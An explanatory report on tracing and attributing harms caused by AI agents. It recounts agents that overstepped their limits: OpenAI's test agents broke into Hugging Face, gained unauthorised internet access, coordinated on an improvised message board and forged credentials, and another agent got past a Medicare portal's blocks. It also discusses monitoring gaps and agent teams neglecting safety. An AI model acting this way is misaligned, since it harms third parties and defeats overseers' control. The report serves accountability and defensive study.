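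According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, after learning of the break-in, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew then that OpenAI was responsible. Reuters' sources dated the first contact to around 20 July, according to The Standard's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

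OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. Agents had started attacking OpenAI's own internal systems, and a security tool flagged their unusual use of credentials there. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover what its agents had done if they had not attacked its own systems.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out that it was responsible by asking the victim to revoke credentials. OpenAI told the public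 on 21 July.

The match worked because both companies had recorded the same distinctive strings. Hugging Face's own evidence seems to have included a useful clue in the server name, but that alone is weak proof because intruders often work through other people's machines, as these agents did.

A wrong guess about who was responsible could have been dangerous. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) expects that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Until 20 July, Hugging Face had no confirmed information about who was responsible to give anyone who suspected a foreign government.

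The agents were looking for answers to hacking tests, and the damage they did was limited. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to an account that Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking tests.

OpenAI could have stopped them earlier:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service, which became an improvised message board. By 26 May, some had gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed both at around that time.
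- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and saw the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI removed their access, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Evidence can therefore be split within one company as well as between two. In June, staff did link the alert to the right test, but they didn't think what they had found was serious enough to stop the test.

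### How long other victims waited

Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it fairly quickly by the standards of 2026.

| Affected party | When it began | Delay before the responsible company was known | How the link emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 days | The two companies compared credentials |
| Philadelphia police | July | About 2 months | Anthropic found and reported the case |
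| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 84 days | OpenAI reviewed its models' activity |
| RubyGems, a software registry | 11 May | About 4 months | Outside researchers found it and OpenAI confirmed it |

The Medicare case began when OpenAI had an internal model research public spending on medicines. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but it still reached non-public files. These included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, report that the government's systems hadn't detected the breach. Australia therefore lacked even the victim's side of the evidence and couldn't begin looking for the agent's owner.

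OpenAI discovered the access in August and emailed the agency on 10 September, a gap it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI took 44 days to find the problem and 40 to report it if the discovery came on 1 August, or 74 and 10 if it came on 31 August. Better tracing could have shortened only the time before discovery. The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took five more days to alert the national cyber security centre.

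The Philadelphia case is the invented murder tip described earlier. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam, so the police had little reason to investigate who had sent it.

In May, agents flooded RubyGems, a distributor of software packages for the Ruby programming language, with malicious packages, forcing it to suspend new sign-ups for several days. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the nonprofit Nightingale Collective linked the packages to OpenAI in September. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. The agents had also used the same retrieval methods as agents in an earlier incident on a German wiki, and had accessed 49 of the same files.

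The "oai" label is weak evidence, since anyone could have typed it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the resemblance to the wiki incident more convincing, because OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. It thereby confirmed that the agents were its own, but not everything in the researchers' account, which includes attempts to steal users' access keys.

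Nightingale's understanding was that OpenAI had never told RubyGems about the incident. Willison considers two explanations and dislikes both: either OpenAI couldn't find the incident in its own logs, or it knew and kept quiet. The wiki incident gives some support to the second, since TNW cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about that incident for weeks without making it public. Two researchers had discovered the wiki incident by searching the open web for signs of stray agents, without a tip or access to OpenAI's systems.

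These four cases can't show how long tracing usually takes, because the table includes only cases that somebody has traced. They were also unusually easy in one respect, since a single company had trained the model, built the agent, deployed it and kept the logs in each case. Tracing a customer's agent could require several companies to cooperate, and some might be unwilling.

### How few agents identify themselves

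If agents identified themselves to the websites they used, much of this investigation would be unnecessary. Staufer and colleagues checked how many do. They selected 30 of 95 candidate products that met their criteria for agency, impact and practicality. For example, an agent had to be publicly available and able to make at least three tool calls without help. Of the 30, 12 were chat applications with tools, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks.

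The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each product, as of 31 December 2025. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, but didn't test how the agents behaved. A second researcher checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the results, and only four gave substantive comments.

| How the agent identifies itself | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
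| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Signs its requests cryptographically | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, while the traffic from six other agents resembles ordinary browser traffic. An agent may identify itself even if its developer hasn't documented how, and some companies may have changed their practices since 2025. But websites need published information to recognise agents, so an undocumented practice is often not much more use to them than none.

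Control over the agents is also divided. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for ChatGPT Agent, and can see some of how people use it. HubSpot, which makes business software, runs the platform behind its Breeze agents but uses OpenAI's models. It lets customers configure the agents and may see only part of what happens afterwards. Perplexity has direct access to the browser in which its agent, Comet, operates. None of the three companies has much control over the outside tools and websites that its agents use.

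Platforms for businesses generally leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Websites may also refuse to serve an agent that identifies itself. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself, while Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching content for a user works "just like a human assistant". That comparison supports giving agents access, since a person may reasonably send an assistant to a shop. It is a weaker argument against making them identify themselves, because people acting for somebody else often have to say so.

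Nearly all of the 30 agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This is encouraging for tracing, because a victim who doesn't know which host to ask would often have only a few companies to try.

### Identifiers and signed requests

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. These measures are meant to cover agents that a company uses only internally, which were involved in all four cases in the table of delays.

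An agent identifier is a code that shows whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. In Rui's case, the builder could register a code for the agent Marta's firm used. The agent would present this code to the reservations platform, which would store it with the booking. Rui could then report the code to the builder, which could look up the account and contact the firm.

A code that identifies only the product would be much less useful. Rui could learn from it which brand of travel agent had made the booking, but thousands of customers might use that brand. Codes that several agents share have a similar weakness. Many of OpenAI's research runs used one common credential for the internal service where the message board appeared, so no one could tell from the credential alone which run had acted. Agents can also create other agents to do part of a task. In 2024, Chan and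 his co-authors warned that there were no methods for determining when this had happened. If the new agent had no code of its own, its actions couldn't be linked through a code to whoever deployed the original agent.

Anyone who sees an unsigned code can copy it, but signing requests makes this harder. The company running the agent holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A successful check shows that the holder of the secret key signed the request and that nobody has since altered the signed parts.

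The signature on a ChatGPT Agent request confirms that the request came from that product, but OpenAI would still have to find the user. A signature also doesn't show what the user asked for or whether the action was a good idea, and it is only as trustworthy as its key is secure. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key for one of the company's internal services and produced administrator credentials that the service accepted as genuine.

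### Activity logs and real-time monitoring

An activity log records what an agent received, what it did and when, ideally with the agent's identifier. After a complaint, an investigator finds the entry for the harmful action and traces it to the account and instructions behind it. Of the 30 agents in the index, ten gave users detailed records of the agent's actions, while 12 either offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. Companies may keep fuller logs than their customers can see.

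Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone asks for them. A company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had none from 18 June by the time OpenAI notified Australia. If it had kept them for 90 days, it could have investigated the Medicare case but not the RubyGems one, which took about four months to emerge. Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for every case in the table, but cases that nobody has found may take longer to emerge.

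Someone also has to search the deployer's logs. OpenAI presumably had records of its agents' activity on RubyGems, but outsiders were the first to link that activity to the company. The deployer may also have the most to lose from an honest search. An independent copy of the logs would help, and the tool provider already has part of one because it receives the agent's requests.

Real-time monitoring examines an agent's activity as it happens, so that a person or program can stop the agent. It could help with tracing because whoever runs the monitoring knows from the start which account is using the agent. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning about this incident, so the next one may be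 harder to catch.

False alarms are a serious problem too. The fifty agents in the earlier example perform 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about 109 alerts a day, of which nine would be real. Staff who have just dismissed a dozen false alarms may dismiss the next alert too.

An alert also achieves little if nobody acts on it. OpenAI is building a system that will end a test automatically if the people on call don't respond quickly. That would solve the problem of unanswered alerts, but in June somebody did answer and made the wrong decision.

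### Matching distinctive content against the host's logs

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require agents to identify themselves at all. It needs a host that keeps logs, and an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, that can act for victims:

1. The victim reports the agent to the authorised body.
2. That body places a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it. In a support conversation, this could be a made-up reference code.
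3. The agent reads the text and sends it to its model as part of a request, so the code appears in the host's log.
4. The authorised body gives the host the code and a narrow period of time to search.
5. The host finds the matching session and account. It can then warn the account holder, suspend the agent or, if the law requires it, hand over information about the account.

A code of six random letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values. Even if each of the 167,000 requests in the busy minute contained a random code of the same form, the chance that any of them matched it by accident would be about one in 13,000. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, this kind of marker worked almost perfectly when the deployer wasn't trying to avoid detection. For deployers who are trying to avoid it, the researchers developed markers made from content the agent needs for its task, such as a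 particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call.

The method works only if the authorised body can reach the agent while it is still active. It would come too late for Rui, because the agent has already cancelled the rooms. But his booking had a confirmation number, which the agent probably passed to the model when it read the confirmation. If the host still had its logs, that number might serve as a marker without anyone having to plant it. The shared credentials in the Hugging Face case worked in much the same way.

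A match identifies an account, which may belong to a builder or to someone whose login has been stolen. Chocron and colleagues also assume that the host handles requests honestly, which is reasonable when the host is looking for one of its customers. In the July break-in, however, OpenAI would have been searching for itself. That is a conflict of interest, so an outside investigator would need direct access to the logs to check OpenAI's answer.

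### Privacy

The records that make an agent traceable can reveal a lot about its user. An agent that manages someone's email, travel and medical appointments produces a log of much of that person's life. Chan and his co-authors note that a deployer may choose not to store what users send, to respect their privacy. This protects users from leaks but makes it harder for people like Rui to find out what happened.

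A permanent identifier would add to the problem, because if Marta's agent showed the same code to an airline, a hotel and a clinic, the three could combine their records. The agent could instead give each site a different code, using codes that only the issuer could link. But then each of the four guesthouses would see one ordinary booking and could not tell that the same agent was holding rooms at the others. The issuer could detect the hoarding only by monitoring its customers across sites, which is the kind of surveillance the separate codes are meant to limit.

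Splitting the knowledge between organisations can reduce the conflict. China's national network identity service, whose rules took effect in July 2025, does this for people. The state verifies someone's identity and issues a code, and online platforms can accept the code without learning the person's name. If agents used a similar system, the reservations platform would know what the agent had done and the issuer would know who was behind it. An investigator would need information from both to identify Marta's firm.

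This protects Marta from the platform, but not from an issuer that can demand the platform's records. When the issuer is the state, the two sets of records may not be separate in practice. The protection would be more convincing if the issuer were independent of the police and a court had to approve each request to combine the records.

Content matching has a similar danger. A government could place a distinctive phrase in a banned article and ask hosts which accounts had read it through an agent. Chocron and colleagues would require search requests to be authenticated and have a legitimate basis, and would have hosts limit and record them for later audit. A machine can also search for an exact string without showing anyone the requests that don't match. These protections are sensible where courts are independent, but elsewhere a host that has built the search tool may find it hard to refuse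 an official demand.

### Concentrated power and self-hosted models

Traceability could also strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. If websites accept only agents with recognised identifiers, whoever issues the identifiers can decide which agents can do business. A small builder might need a competitor's permission. Companies that host agents would also hold the logs needed to investigate incidents, including incidents that involve them.

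An open standard for signatures makes the first of these problems less serious. ChatGPT Agent uses a published standard, so in principle any builder can create a key and any website can check it without going through OpenAI. Websites still have to decide which keys to trust, and many will probably favour well-known companies. An independent register with clear admission rules would be fairer, but somebody would have to pay for it and handle appeals.

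The most difficult objection is that some people run models on their own computers, where no outside host has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. A rule that applies only to hosted agents might encourage people who plan to cause harm to run their own. Chan and his co-authors suggest that companies renting out computing power could help oversee large deployments of this kind, but that would not cover models running on users' own hardware.

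Companies can also have good reasons to run a model privately. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials and attack records inside the company. A ban on self-hosting would have ruled out this approach.

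Investigators can still try to trace a self-hosted agent by conventional means, because it needs an account to book a room, a payment card to pay for it, and a network address to connect from. Websites can also require a verified identity for actions that could do serious harm, whatever model the agent runs on. A reservations platform might let anyone search for a room but require a verified account to hold twelve. That wouldn't identify every agent, but Rui would know whom to ask about the rooms.

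## Finding the cause when many people and systems contributed

By the end of July 2026, it was publicly known that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and both companies had detailed records of the attack. The cause was still hard to identify. The agents had gone beyond their task, but OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards. Its staff had let the tests continue after an alert in June, and the company had resumed them in July after an outage. A different decision at any of these points might have prevented the break-in.

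### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article about government officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. For example, a minister may have trusted her advisers, who relied on figures from another department, while the clerks followed the policy they received, so each of them can truthfully point to somebody else.

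Thompson preferred to ask what each official had contributed, and whether ignorance or pressure excused it. He rejected two more convenient approaches: blaming whoever is in charge, which punishes people for things they may have had no way to prevent, and blaming the whole organisation, which holds no individual responsible. His approach requires someone to work out first what each official contributed.

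In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and made it the first of four barriers to accountability:

1. *Many hands.* Designers, programmers, testers and managers, often at several companies, build a system together.
2. *Bugs.* People regard errors in software as inevitable, so nobody feels obliged to answer for a particular one.
3. *The computer as scapegoat.* People blame the machine and stop looking for whoever built or used it.
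4. *Ownership without liability.* Companies claim the rights to their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. Programming errors, poor testing, and the manufacturer's decision to use software instead of hardware safety locks all contributed.

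All four barriers apply to AI agents. The last three are mostly habits and contract terms, which people could change. For example, a customer could refuse to accept "models make mistakes" as an explanation. The problem of many hands would remain even if everyone were honest and willing to pay, because they might still not know whose contribution caused the harm.

### One harm with three causes

Suppose Marta tells her agent to cancel the rooms her group no longer needs. It also cancels the rooms of her firm's sales team, who arrive in Lisbon with nowhere to sleep. Three things went wrong:

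- The model overstepped its instructions (M).
- The deployer, Marta's firm, had given the agent an administrator's login, which can cancel any of the firm's bookings (D).
- The tool, in this case the reservations platform, never checked whether a login had permission to cancel a particular booking (T).

The platform would have refused the cancellation if the login had been an ordinary one and the check had worked. But an administrator's login would have passed the check, and an ordinary login would also have worked if there had been no check. The harm therefore happens if M occurs with either D or T. In this case all three occurred.

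Lawyers often begin by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" a particular contribution. Without M, the sales team keeps its rooms. Without D, the agent still cancels them because the platform doesn't check, and without T, it still cancels them because it has an administrator's login. So only M passes the test. The firm and the platform each avoid being counted as a cause because the other was careless too, even though the sales team would have kept its rooms if both had been careful.

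A recent proposal for AI agents has the same weakness. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's decisions were removed or neutralised. By this measure, M's contribution is 1, and D's and T's are both 0. They then assign responsibility in proportion to contribution, among parties who could reasonably have foreseen the harm. One of their rules is meant to stop parties from using a system's complexity to avoid responsibility, but it works only when a party's contribution is above zero. The firm and the platform would therefore again bear no responsibility.

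In the proposal's defence, Hu and colleagues present their measure as a theoretical reference point that investigators would have to estimate, and real contributions are rarely exactly zero. If the agent would have given up one time in five with an ordinary login, the firm's contribution rises to 0.2. But a careless firm's contribution would still shrink whenever another party's carelessness would have made the firm's precaution useless.

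The Shapley value gives all three a share. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains of a coalition. It is calculated by adding the contributions one at a time, in every possible order, and counting how often adding each one produces the harm.

| Order of adding the contributions | Contribution that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| M, D, T | D |
| M, T, D | T |
| D, M, T | M |
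| D, T, M | M |
| T, M, D | M |
| T, D, M | M |

M completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. D and T each complete it once and get 1/6.

These shares seem fairer, but they depend on how many parties contributed. As more parties neglect a safeguard, the share of each one that neglected it shrinks. If ten parties had each left an opening instead of two, M's share would rise to 10/11 and each of the ten would get 1/110. The shares also depend on who counts as one party. If a single company had supplied both the login and the platform, its share would be 1/2, compared with a total of 1/3 for two separate companies. It could reduce its share by moving the platform into a subsidiary.

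Neither method accounts for what each party knew, what its duties were, or how easily it could have prevented the harm, all of which could matter to a court apportioning damages. Adding a permission check might take the platform's engineers a few days, whereas nobody yet knows how to train a model that never exceeds its authority. The platform may therefore be the best place to prevent a repeat, even though its share of this harm is zero or one sixth, depending on the method.

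Both methods also need a complete list of contributions and a rule for how they combine. After a real incident, investigators have to work these out from the records, and they may disagree about what to include. For example, Marta's instruction isn't on the list, though a clearer instruction might have prevented the problem.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Engineers who repair agents usually ask only why a particular run failed. Many systems divide a task among several agents, such as one that plans, one that browses the web and one that writes code. To attribute a failure in these systems, engineers have to identify both the agent and the step responsible, which is difficult because a mistake at step 5 may not become visible until step 30.

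Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first large test of whether AI models can identify which agent caused a failure, and at what step. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed attempts to answer practical questions. In 126 of these runs, a program assembled the team of agents. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a system of five agents designed by hand. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the decisive error in each run, defined as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is a kind of but-for test. If several mistakes qualified, the rule was to name the earliest.

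The best accuracy in the original paper was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Later methods have done much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, August 2026) used a model to convert each log into a graph showing which earlier outputs each part of the run had drawn on. A model then followed the links backwards from the failure and checked them against the log. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reported results from a related method on the whole dataset.

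| Results on Who&When | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Best results in the original 2025 paper | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| August 2026, automatically assembled teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| August 2026, hand-designed system | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| October 2026, both parts together | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Combining the two August results gives about 69% for naming the agent and 47% for naming the step, so the October method did somewhat better. An earlier method still has the highest score for naming the agent on the hand-designed part, at 72.4%.

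Much of the improvement probably came from better models. When Bakish and colleagues gave Opus 5 the whole log without the graph, it named the right step in 46.4% of runs from the automatically assembled teams. Adding the graph raised this by about nine percentage points. They also report that 84% of their answers for these teams were within three steps of the label, but a guess would often land that close, because a typical run has only about ten steps and the window can cover seven of them. The hand-designed system's runs have a median of about 33 steps, so 29.3% is far better than guessing.

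Better records also help. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with everything each agent had received, including its instructions and tool results, whereas Who&When records only what the agents produced. With the full records, a model identified the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%, compared with 54% and 17% from the outputs alone. Letting the model re-run parts of the task to check its answers raised step accuracy to 33%. For an investigator, a log of an agent's messages is therefore a poor substitute for a log that also shows what the agent was responding to.

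An engineer can use a method that identifies the right agent 72% of the time, because checking a wrong suspect takes an hour or two. The same method would be a poor basis for penalising anyone, since its result would be wrong in more than one case in four.

### Whether experts agree on the answer

These scores are calculated as if the experts' labels were correct, but the experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those cases by discussion.

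*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations. For its dataset, MP-Bench, three experts independently examined 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, while 56.1% were marked by only one expert. Some of the disagreement was about what the agents should have tried. For example, if agents write code to solve a problem, an expert who expects them to search the web first will consider that a mistake, while another will find it reasonable.

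They conclude that models had scored badly because the tests demanded a single answer. When they compared the models' ranking of suspect steps with the experts' combined ranking, the models did much better than chance. But on the hand-designed system, the best model scored only 0.44, where a perfect match scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.13. The models evidently had trouble even when the test allowed several answers.

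The experts may also have disagreed partly because they had no shared rule for what counted as contributing. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a stricter definition, and the annotators agreed fairly well before any discussion, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A strict definition can produce agreement without settling who was at fault. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to verify facts, misses the error. Under the Who&When rule, the first agent is responsible because the invention would usually be the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point where failure became inevitable. They would blame the verifier, because the run could still have succeeded until the verifier missed the error. Both rules are useful, but a company could choose whichever one puts the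 blame on another company's agent.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports further signs that labelling a single step as the cause of a failure can miss earlier or additional faults. Claude re-read 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, and recorded where the fault first entered. In 37 of the 88, Claude put the origin earlier than the human labellers had, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption and the labelled step acted on it. Claude also found that a second, independent fault contributed to the failure in 34 of the 95 runs. No human has checked how reliable Claude's labels are, so these numbers are rough.

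They also ran a text search of the original logs, which required no judgement. In 26 of the 58 runs from the hand-designed system, the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent that was coordinating the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, the human labellers blamed an agent other than the coordinator. They may be partly right, since the agent they named could already have gone wrong before the filter cut off the coordinator. But the content filter can't be given as the cause in a test where every possible answer is an agent, and the filter cut off the coordinator in almost half of the runs on which models score worst.

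### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can avoid arguments about what caused a failure by causing it deliberately. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark called Who&When Pro. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 12,326 runs. Liu's team took a run that had succeeded, introduced an error at one step, and let the agents continue from there. They kept the run only if it then failed, so the planted error is known to have caused the failure.

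Models do far better on these runs. Deng and colleagues' method named the right step in 80.3% of the 300 runs they tested, and the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs they used for that measure. Even the simplest approach, giving GLM-5.2 the whole log and asking it for the step, scored 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on the original Who&When. The higher scores could mean that many of the original questions had no clear answer, or that planted errors are easier to spot.

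Planted errors are easier to spot, at least for a program that has learned what they look like. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined the two agent systems in the Who&When Pro benchmark that record the agents' reasoning. A simple trained classifier found the planted error in 95–100% of runs, even though it read each step in isolation. In one of the systems, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the planted error, and models trained on the benchmark learned to rely on this. They scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added some reasoning after the error.

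Models without this training lost at most nine points, so they were probably not relying on where the reasoning stopped. That makes the 69.7% more credible as a measure of real ability, although planted mistakes may be cruder than the ones agents make on their own.

High scores can also come from guessing where errors usually are. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. On their data, a rule that always names the last step as the cause of the failure matches the label 67–96% of the time. In most of these failures the agent gave up, and the convention in such cases is to label the last step. When the researchers replayed 596 failures to look for a step that had made success impossible, they found such a step in only 66 of them. On failures with a confirmed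 decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

This doesn't explain the results on Who&When, where the decisive errors tend to come early in the log, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026). Naagarajan and Streif also found that several published methods still clearly outperform position rules on other datasets. But their replays raise a problem for tracing a failure to one step, because an agent that could have recovered at any time and never did may not have failed at any particular step.

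Weak tools explain much of the original low scores. Step accuracy on the same dataset rose from 14.2% to 52.7% while the labels stayed the same, so most of the questions evidently had an answer that a better method could find. It is harder to tell whether the remaining errors come from weak tools or from questions without a single answer. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from the logs provided, which would limit realistic accuracy to around 79%, plus some lucky guesses. Disagreement between experts probably lowers that limit further, but nobody has measured by how much.

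A ranked list of suspects is more useful for repairing a system than one forced answer, and models can already produce reasonable lists. Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would settle less about accountability than it seems to, because they test only whether a model can identify which agent in the log went wrong and at which step. In the case of the sales team's rooms, the answer would be the step where the agent cancelled them, which is M. The firm chose the administrator's login before the run began, and the platform left out its check years earlier, so neither decision is a step in the log.

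### Broken chains of delegation

To connect a step in a log with decisions like these, an investigator needs to know who passed the task to whom. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this information gets lost. Agent A delegates a task to agent B. Agent B uses a skill, an add-on that another company wrote, and the skill requests data from an outside service, which returns sensitive data. Agent B appears responsible because the log shows that it made the request, but not that agent A started the task or that the software selected the skill while the task was running.

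The chain behind an agent's action runs from the user through the agent, the skill and the tool to the outside service. Two proposed measures describe how much of this chain an investigator can recover. Attribution Completeness is the fraction of actions for which the full chain is recoverable, and Attribution Chain Depth is the average number of recoverable links.

Completeness and depth can rank two systems differently. Suppose each action has a chain of five links. One system keeps all five for 60 out of 100 actions but only the last two for the other 40. Its completeness, the share of actions with a full chain, is 60%, and its depth, the average number of links kept, is 3.8. Another system always loses only the first link, which is the user. Its depth is higher, at 4, but its completeness is zero because no action can be traced to the person who asked for it. Nian and colleagues sensibly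 use only completeness to decide whether a system is auditable, and treat depth as a diagnostic.

An auditor needs to know what happened, in what context, who was responsible, whether the agent followed the rules, and whether anyone has altered the record. A single missing detail can make one of these questions unanswerable. If a user must approve each payment but the log doesn't record approvals, nobody can determine whether the agent broke that rule, however many other events the log contains.

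Context can also change the meaning of an action. In another of their examples, an agent sends an email with a human's approval. The log leaves out that a policy check blocked an earlier version and that the agent then changed the text and tried again. Without that history, an auditor can't tell a routine message from an attempt to get around the policy.

In one set of tests, checking each action beforehand and storing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so delay is probably not the main obstacle to keeping such records. It is harder to get several companies to record the same chain of actions in compatible ways, when some of them may prefer that nobody can follow it.

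Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This goes a little too far, because a platform could still hold Marta's firm accountable, in a limited sense, even if the builder had deleted its logs.

A complete chain also doesn't measure how much each party contributed. In the three-cause example, it would only list the possible causes: the firm supplied the login, the model chose the cancellation and the platform carried it out. Many harms don't follow a chain at all. Nian and colleagues note that when an outcome depends on several agents working side by side, the investigator has to reconstruct a network of interactions.

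### When every agent leaves safety to the others

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the cost goal was to spend an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 or more per patient. The agents therefore could not meet both goals.

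Each team had eight programmers and a manager that divided the work into eight parts. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs the model built alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and between 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. In a second task, which was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tested a model only by itself, or in only one kind of team, could not have predicted these results.

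The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Here "responsibility" means only an assigned job. In teams, agents were less likely to test the finished program, so they found harmful results less often. When they did find harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across the five models, the average gap on the sepsis task was 24 points. It fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours statistically explain 84% of the gap.

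That percentage is less certain than the gap. The researchers controlled whether an agent worked alone or in a team, but not whether it tested the program, and another model judged the transcripts. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

A similar pattern appears in the failed runs that Claude re-read for Wang and colleagues. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. Without single agents for comparison, we can't conclude that working in a team was the reason.

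Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team.

| Change to the team | Improvement |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 12 points (not statistically significant) |
| A safety document, written by the manager before dividing up the work | 15 points |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 points |
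| Both the document and the lead | 32 points |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Naming a safety lead made the team test more and find more problems. The document had almost no effect on testing, and seems to have helped by making each agent more cautious in its own part. Since the two work differently, it makes sense that combining them was the most reliable approach. The combination also worked best on the news task, although for one model it closed only part of the gap.

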